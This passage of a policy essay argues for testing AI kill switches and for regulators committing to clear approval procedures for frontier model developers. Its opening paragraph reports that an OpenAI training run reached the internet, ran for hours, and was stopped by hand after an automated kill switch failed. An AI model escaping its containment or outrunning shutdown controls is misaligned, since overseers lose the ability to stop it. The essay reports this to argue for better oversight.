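It matters that a kill switch is tested. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to flag the training run that had reached the internet, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch had failed and engineers had to stop the model by hand. Two days earlier, California's governor had ordered experts to work on a kill switch for rogue frontier models. A legal power to order a shutdown would have been little help on the 20th, because OpenAI already wanted to stop the run and its switch did not work.

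Developers can raise the serious objection that a regulator with all six measures in place has promised them almost nothing. A company will spend less on preparing a safe public launch, and on better safeguards for it, if the regulator might refuse for reasons nobody could have foreseen. This effect on future investment matters even though the money already spent is sunk. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the US government's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that he wanted the government informed at each step without "holding people back".

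The regulator can address much of this by committing to a procedure while leaving the result open. It could promise the developer a decision within 30 days of a complete application, name the tests, and say who will decide. It could also promise the thirty firms 90 days' notice before any non-urgent withdrawal. A developer can estimate the financial cost of a known chance of refusal and write the same terms into its contracts with customers. Of the six measures, a late change of decision-maker fits these promises least well, so the regulator should either announce the change at the start or not make it.
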